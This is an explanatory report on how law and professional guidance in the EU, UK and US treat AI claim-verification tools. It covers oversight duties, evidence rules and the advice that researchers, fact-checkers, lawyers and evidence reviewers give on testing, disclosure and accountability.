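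For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before using it, assess its likely impact, provide human oversight and offer people a remedy or appeal. If they can't meet these requirements, they must stop using it. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that agencies can get waivers if they can justify them. The memorandum, M-25-21, is an instruction from one part of the government to another, so a rejected applicant would normally have to rely on the agency's appeal process or on other laws. It also doesn't bind the states, so it would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, which belonged to a state agency.

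### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the use their makers intend. It binds the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. An annex lists the high-risk uses, and several of them describe claim verification fairly well.

The entry on justice covers systems that courts, or those acting for them, use to help research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. A tool that told a judge whether a precedent supported an argument would probably fall within it. A law firm's citation checker is outside it, even if the firm uses the checker on a brief that goes to a judge. Other entries cover systems that the police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits or to reclaim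 benefits already paid.

The recital on the administration of justice, a non-binding introductory passage that guides interpretation, says that AI may support judges' decision-making but must not replace it. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

A supplier can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, does not profile people and does not materially influence the outcome. Software that looks up whether a cited case exists might qualify. That argument would be much harder to make for software that labels a witness's statement "refuted", since people use such a label because it may influence the outcome.

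Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them for human oversight. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppliers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The figures would help buyers more if they separated false alarms from missed falsehoods. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision about them on a listed system's output. Anyone can complain to a national regulator about an infringement.

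Most of this does not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For the uses listed in the annex, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The original date was August 2026. So a court in the EU can use a verification tool in December 2026 before any of the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems take effect.

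National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the delay as a broad pause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are more cosmetic than real, and that they have only given the EU more time. If that criticism leads to further amendments, the duties that start in 2027 may differ from those now in the law.

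The Act's definition of AI may leave a bigger gap than its dates. The Act is not meant to cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people, so a system like Robodebt, which divided annual pay by 26, might not count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers any automated processing.

### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

A party may also offer a tool's verdict as evidence at trial. Suppose an insurer runs an injured worker's statements through a tool and wants to show the jury that the tool marked one of them "refuted". If an expert witness relied on the tool, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply. Under that rule, the insurer has to show that the expert used sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably to the case. It is not clear that Rule 702 applies if the only witness is an employee who merely ran the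 tool.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. Under the rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as an expert's testimony (*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The committee published the draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments (*Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026).

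Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, summarises the dispute in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Supporters such as the American Civil Liberties Union said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few opponents saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

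A more serious objection is that the rule could let in evidence that courts would otherwise exclude. NACDL (2026), the association of American criminal defence lawyers, complained that the draft "explicitly envisions" evidence offered without experts. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A party with a weak case might prefer a program to a human expert because the other side cannot cross-examine a program.

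The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026, and the new version addresses much of this objection. It would cover only "artificial intelligence", which it defines. The party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The accompanying note suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

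The insurer in the example would probably struggle under this version. Under the note, judges should ask whether anyone has tested the system in conditions similar enough to those of the case. A low overall error rate on a benchmark would be weak proof if the benchmark's base rate differed from that of real insurance claims. The judge would also consider whether independent evaluators had tested the tool and whether the worker's lawyers had enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, courts should exclude the output in most cases under the note, though an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and presenting good validation studies.

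None of this is law. The committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment until it had consulted technical experts. The judiciary's Standing Committee, which supervises it, made the same decision in June, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a symposium on whether the rule is needed was due in October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

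The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. A party that called a video fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. Lawyers might well use a detection program's verdict to make the first showing. Rule 707 might not prevent this, because its revised heading refers to evidence "presented at trial", and judges deciding whether to admit evidence are not bound by most of the evidence rules. Furman reports that in a survey by the judiciary's research centre, only fifteen judges said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

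### Guidance for judges

Rule 707 wouldn't cover a judge or clerk who ran a checker in chambers, since no party would be offering its output as evidence. Guidance from judicial and international bodies covers some of this use, but doesn't itself give the parties a remedy. Parties may not find out that a judge used a checker. If they do, and think the judge relied on a wrong verdict from it, they have to appeal in the usual way.

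The oldest of these documents is the 2018 ethical charter of the CEPEJ, the justice commission of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The charter sets five principles for AI in judicial systems. The most relevant here is "under user control", which means that legal professionals should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result, and that the result should not bind them. A tool that returned only "refuted", without a source passage the user could open, would not meet this principle.

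UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals treat AI as an aid to judges and leave the decision, and responsibility for it, with people.

The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in 2023 and has since revised it. The guidance makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and tells them to check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. It describes chatbots as a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently. A judge could therefore use software to pick out suspicious citations in a brief, but would then have to look them up. The guidance also says that judges generally do not have to describe the research behind a judgment, so a lawyer might never learn that a program had marked a genuine quotation as false.

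### One rejected application

A woman applies to a public office for rent assistance, which is available to people who have lived in the area for five years. She writes that she has been at the same address since March 2021. The office's tool compares this with the residents' register, finds an entry dated 2023 and returns "refuted". An official rejects the application. The entry was dated 2023 only because the office that keeps the register created a new one when the street was renumbered.

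Her rights depend first on where she lives and on what the official did. The third column of results applies only if the office is a federal agency.

| What the official did | EU (GDPR) | United Kingdom | United States (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the tool reject her | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed, with the four safeguards | High-impact |
| Approved the verdict without opening the file | Probably the same, after SCHUFA | Probably the same | High-impact, on OPM's reading |
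| Read the file and decided independently | Probably outside Article 22 | Outside the rules on automated decisions | Probably not high-impact |

In the EU, the most likely exception is a national law that authorises automated decisions on rent support. A law that merely required the office to pay the benefit would not be enough, because the law must also provide safeguards. Without such a law, the office had no right to decide on the basis of the verdict alone, even if the verdict was correct. From December 2027 the AI Act should also apply, since the tool judges eligibility for a benefit. Whether the Act applies depends mainly on the tool's purpose, so the office would still have oversight duties even if the official had read every page.

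In the UK, the office could lawfully let the tool decide, but it would have to tell the woman about the decision and let her challenge it. In the United States, a federal agency would have to offer her a remedy or an appeal. If the office were a state or city one, she would have to look for a remedy in other laws.

The last row of the table is the most troubling. A conscientious official who opens the register will see the same misleading entry and may well agree with the tool. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the woman has fewer rights under these rules than if the official had read nothing. She needs a chance to explain the renumbering before the office decides. General administrative law may give her that chance, but the rules on automated decisions do so only when the official's part was too small to count.

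Even when an applicant can contest the decision, she may have to find an old lease or gas bill to prove her case. None of these rules directly prevents an office from putting the burden of proof on the applicant, as Robodebt did.

### Advisory and nominal uses

Offices can avoid much of this law by calling a verdict advice. A tool might reject nobody and only decide which applicants receive a letter asking for more documents. Some people won't receive this seemingly minor letter, and others will give up. The SCHUFA judgment may cover such cases, because the CJEU read "decision" broadly and looked at what happens in practice. A court would still have to find that the letter affected people significantly, which nobody can safely predict.

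In the opposite case, nominal review, an official formally decides but adds nothing. OPM's explanation and the British "meaningful" test both address this, and SCHUFA does so indirectly. Nominal review is hard to prove, because an applicant can rarely show that nobody opened the file. Records of which documents the official opened would help, as would figures on how often officials depart from the automated verdicts. The experiments on human review also showed that an official can read the evidence honestly and still follow a wrong verdict, which no legal definition of involvement can prevent.

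Some people and claims fall outside these protections however the software is used. The GDPR protects only living people, so a charity that loses a grant over a wrong verdict on its accounts cannot invoke Article 22. A lawyer who trusts a citation checker has professional duties and may be sanctioned, but none of the laws on automated decisions stops a firm from filing a brief based on the checker's verdict. If a ministry drops an accurate statistic because a chatbot labelled it false, nobody receives a decision they could contest.

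## What do researchers and professional bodies advise?

A ministry that drops an accurate statistic because a chatbot rejected it may not break any law on automated decisions, but it would be ignoring advice from the people who build such systems. Su and colleagues, who made the chart benchmark ClimateViz, address "automated verification in policy or legal contexts" in their ethics statement. They wrote that they intended the benchmark solely for academic research and that nobody should use the outputs of models trained or evaluated on it "in isolation for critical decision-making".

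Taken literally, that warning is broad. The models Su and colleagues evaluated include the commercial products GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and most users of those products had never heard of ClimateViz. The researchers didn't build the models and can't set terms for their use.

Zhang and colleagues also want people to treat CoVer, their system for weighing conflicting evidence, as a decision-support tool "rather than an authority", because a wrong label can suppress accurate information. Aarnes and Setty use almost the same words about checking numbers, add that human oversight "remains essential", and endorse no model for real fact-checking.

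Forcha and colleagues are more specific about CLAIMGATE, their assistant for traffic stops. They call it a research prototype whose output is not legal or medical advice. They say it would need expert review, tests on diverse speakers and a clear explanation to users that "not covered" does not mean false before it could be deployed. They also say that "supported" means only that a retrieved rule agrees with the claim, and that the claim may still be wrong in some circumstances. A developer could act on this list much more easily than on a call for "human oversight", which an official could claim to provide while approving verdicts without opening the sources.

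### Whom the warnings reach

All four warnings appear near the end of their papers, and none is in the abstract. An engineer who downloads the data may never see the warning, and an official who later uses the engineer's product almost certainly won't.

Su and colleagues released the ClimateViz data and code under "a permissive research license". The phrase is ambiguous, because permissive licences usually allow almost any use. If the terms do limit use to research, they could stop a company from training a commercial chart checker on ClimateViz, but they could not stop an official from asking Gemini about a chart.

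Some licences restrict how people may use a model. The licence for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. But to enforce this, the licensor has to discover a breach and be willing to go to court, and a ministry's internal use of a model would leave few public traces.

The warnings are also in tension with the reasons researchers give for their work. Su and colleagues hope that ClimateViz will help build systems that support "scientific decision-making in high-stakes domains". Forcha and colleagues want to help drivers, police officers, patients and clinicians make better decisions. Researchers can consistently develop a system for a use it isn't yet ready for. But CLAIMGATE has to keep up with a conversation, so it typically answers within two seconds of the end of a stretch of speech. Even if experts reviewed the system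 before its release, nobody could review each verdict during a traffic stop. A driver who sees "supported" will probably take it as advice, however the paper describes it.

### What researchers say their systems are for

In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined the stated purposes of 100 highly cited papers. Two of the three researchers read each paper's introduction, and sometimes its abstract, and noted who was meant to use the system, how, and why. A paper could have several purposes.

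In 22% of the papers, a purpose was to automate fact-checking fully, and in 18%, to help professional or citizen journalists write fact-checks. One of the hundred papers proposed a lie detector for police or courtrooms. In 56%, the purpose was at least partly vague. Typically, the researchers said their system would identify misinformation but not whether somebody would then delete it, label it or pass it to a journalist. One example is FEVER, which Vlachos himself helped to create. Its introduction describes the growing demand for verification and then presents a new dataset, but does not specify who would use it.

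Only 18% of the clear purposes were based on earlier research suggesting that the plan could work, and none of the vague ones were. One paper was cited as evidence that full automation was effective, but it had only suggested that the task might be relevant.

The annotators read only the papers' openings, so they would have missed a warning in an ethics section. Some of the papers may therefore have been clearer about use than the figures show.

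Schlichtkrull and colleagues make five recommendations to researchers:

- Name the intended users.
- Explain what those users would do with the output.
- Consider people other than journalists, such as content moderators and ordinary social media users.
- Make sure that the method suits the use, and the use suits the goal.
- Test whether the proposed use works.

The fourth would rule out presenting a program that only assigns labels as a replacement for fact-checkers, whose main work is finding and explaining evidence. For the fifth, they point to a 2020 experiment in which online workers judged claims more accurately after reading evidence briefs written by a system. They also warn that evidence can mislead. A reader who sees ten passages supporting a claim may not notice that all ten came from one source.

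These recommendations would help buyers as well as researchers. If researchers state that their system is for fact-checkers who will read every source, a law firm can see that relying on the verdicts alone is a different use, which nobody has tested. But researchers face no penalty for ignoring the advice. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say that they did not want to create another conference checklist, and that an existing one already covers intended use.

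Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, repeated the exercise with software on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024.

| Stated purpose or method | 100 highly cited papers | 102 papers from 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated fact-checking | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| Help for people writing fact-checks | 18.0% | 27.5% |
| Taking over the work of human fact-checkers | 24.0% | 3.9% |
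| Generating justifications | 9.0% | 21.6% |

Researchers seem to have moved towards what professional fact-checkers say they want. Vague purposes became more common too, according to Chamoun and colleagues.

The comparison is rough, because people labelled the first set of papers and a system built on Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the second. On papers that people had also labelled, the system scored about 50 out of 100 at recognising full automation and 57 at recognising assistance. Chamoun and colleagues argue that small errors cancel out across many papers, but this happens only if the system errs about equally in both directions. If it missed half of the papers proposing full automation, there would really be 16 rather than eight, a modest fall from 22. The rise in vagueness is also doubtful, since the system sometimes defaulted to a vague category when uncertain.

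Their own warning is a good model for others, though. In it, they report that about 76% of the fact-checking papers the system called vague really were vague. They recommend the system for studying trends and giving writers feedback, and rule it out for peer review and decisions on accepting papers.

### Guidance for evidence reviews

The most detailed professional advice comes from people who write evidence syntheses, such as systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers and assesses all the studies on a question, and often informs medical guidelines and government policy. Reviewers can use AI to decide which studies are relevant, extract results and judge how biased a study may be. As in claim verification, the software reads a text and returns a judgement that somebody may rely on.

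The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). According to Thomas and Hair in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a group drawn from review organisations surveyed the field, received 164 responses and published a first version in September 2024. More than 30 people later joined as authors. *GUEST* (2026), which offers preliminary guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, cites a 2026 edition of RAISE.

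*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for using AI in reviews for Cochrane (best known for medical reviews), the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour of the review, and they remain accountable for the result. They must report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", giving its name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations. They must also justify the choice of tool and declare any interest in it. They generally don't need to report using AI to correct spelling.

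This advice is stronger than a warning in a research paper because the user has to show that the tool is suitable. Thomas and Hair describe three outcomes. A team can proceed if the tool has been validated for the proposed use and its limits are manageable. It can proceed with extra safeguards if the tool is promising but the evidence has gaps. It should not proceed if the tool has not been validated for that use or is too opaque to assess.

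A team may have to run its own test, particularly if earlier tests covered a different subject. But Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how well a tool must perform. One possible standard is the performance of a person working alone. Flemyng and colleagues cite a trial that estimated a 13% risk that a person screening abstracts alone would wrongly exclude a relevant study.

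If a team tests a tool on abstracts that include 20 relevant studies, the tool could find all 20 and still not be shown, with 95% confidence, to be better than one person. A tool that misses 14% of relevant studies would get the same perfect score about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that the tool misses fewer than 5%, the team would need 59 relevant studies and no misses. If one abstract in 20 is relevant, people would first have to screen about 1,180 abstracts by hand, which is more work than a small review itself. Flemyng and colleagues accept that such tests take time and skill, and leave each team to decide whether the gain is worth it.

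They suggest a less demanding use, with the AI as a second reviewer alongside a person. If the person misses 13% of relevant studies and the AI misses 10%, a team that keeps every study either one selects would miss only 1.3%. This assumes that their errors are independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because a badly written abstract can mislead both.

In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Cochrane's group on rapid reviews, which answer urgent questions with quicker methods, tells authors not to fully automate a review "or any of its methodological steps", though it encourages AI that improves quality.

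RAISE also allows some use of tools whose accuracy is unknown. *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (2026) describes quick, AI-assisted maps of the research on a subject. If nobody has shown that a map is accurate enough for decisions, RAISE allows it only for "exploratory and supplementary" purposes, such as helping officials choose where to commission a full review. This is a sensible way to use unproven verdicts, because the full review can still reveal a mistake. The map's makers must also ensure that nobody presents it as a comprehensive account, which will be difficult once an official has pasted it into a briefing.

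The endorsement of RAISE is not independent. Nine of the 13 people who wrote the joint statement also wrote the RAISE recommendations. One of the people leading RAISE designed EPPI-Reviewer, a program for managing reviews, according to their disclosure in speaker notes published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The people involved have declared these interests, as RAISE recommends that reviewers do.

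### Fact-checkers, lawyers and government analysts

Fact-checkers had professional rules before chatbots existed. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) has a code of principles for organisations that publish fact-checks. Signatories agree to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, and to check the key parts of a claim against more than one source where they can. They also try to contact whoever made the claim, and they publish a corrections policy. Most of Grok's answers in early 2026 would have failed the rule on sources because they neither named nor linked to one.

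Full Fact's own rule goes further, requiring people to write and review every check. The IFCN code applies only to organisations that sign it, so it does not cover chatbots such as Grok.

The main national advice for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It tells lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before they submit it to a court. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to read every contract in a large set.

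This is practical advice, but a small sample is weak evidence of accuracy. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, or almost 60 wrong summaries in a set of 1,000. That may be tolerable in a first look at a company's contracts, but not if one missed clause could make a deal fail.

The opinion is advisory. Recorded cases of American lawyers citing false material still rose steeply in 2025, but many more lawyers were probably using AI by then, so the rise doesn't show that the advice had no effect.

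The guidance for British government analysts is mostly about analysis in general. The Code of Practice for Statistics gives each department's chief statistician authority over methods and publication, and says statisticians should correct errors openly. The Aqua Book, which covers government analysis more widely, calls for checks in proportion to the risk and for work that somebody else could repeat. A chatbot's verdict is hard to repeat because the company can change the model at any time. An official who relies on such a verdict should at least save the question, the answer, the sources and the date.

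Under the Government Communication Service's policy on generative AI, staff should not use it to create misleading content. Automatically checking each figure would not be enough to meet that standard, because a claim can be accurate and still mislead, as the one about NHS appointments did.

### Which advice works?

The table compares what the four groups ask for.

| | Evidence reviewers | Fact-checkers | American lawyers | British government analysts |
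|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on one's own material | Expected where AI makes judgements, unless existing evidence is enough | Full Fact relies on human review of each check | Suggested for large, repetitive tasks | In proportion to risk |
| Disclosure | Tool, version, purpose, limits and interests | Sources and methods | To clients, in some circumstances | Methods and limitations |
| Records | Prompts and outputs published where practical | Enough for a reader to repeat the check | Largely a matter for each firm | Enough for another analyst to repeat the work |
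| Responsible person | The review's authors | The publisher | The lawyer and any supervisor | The chief statistician, for official statistics |
| Correction | Left to the journals | A public corrections policy | A duty to correct false statements made to a court | Open correction of errors |

The case for testing a tool on one's own material is the strongest, because a tool's reliability can change completely with the material. VeriFin's rejections, for example, were mostly right for one model's answers and mostly wrong for another's. A user could not have seen that difference in a published average. A large enough test is expensive, but several firms or departments could share the cost if they check similar material with the same version of a tool.

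Disclosure and records make mistakes easier to trace, though they do not make a verdict more accurate. If a developer finds that one version of a model misreads minus signs, an office that recorded the version and date of each check can find the affected verdicts. If the office had written only "checked with AI", it would have to redo every check.

Naming a responsible person is easy, but it achieves little if that person lacks time or better evidence. Agency staff in Michigan and court attorneys in Los Angeles both let errors through. If reviewers have only a few minutes per case, an office cannot require a person to oversee every verdict unless it hires more people or checks fewer claims. Research-integrity experts raised a similar objection to penalties for careless authors, doubting that arXiv could enforce its ban at scale.

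Statcheck reports posted publicly on PubPeer had some effect in getting errors corrected, whereas private letters had none. But publishing reports also exposes people to false alarms, so the person accused needs a chance to reply first.

There is less evidence about whether guidance changes what organisations do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on responsible AI in general, finds that many practitioners had never used or even heard of the tools and frameworks meant for them. More recently, some companies have made checklists and internal audits compulsory, which may increase use without improving results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites a study in which about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

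Evidence reviewers may be the first to get better data. Thomas and Hair cite an April 2026 Cochrane protocol for testing automated and semi-automated methods in real reviews. The results could help the field agree on how many missed studies are acceptable.
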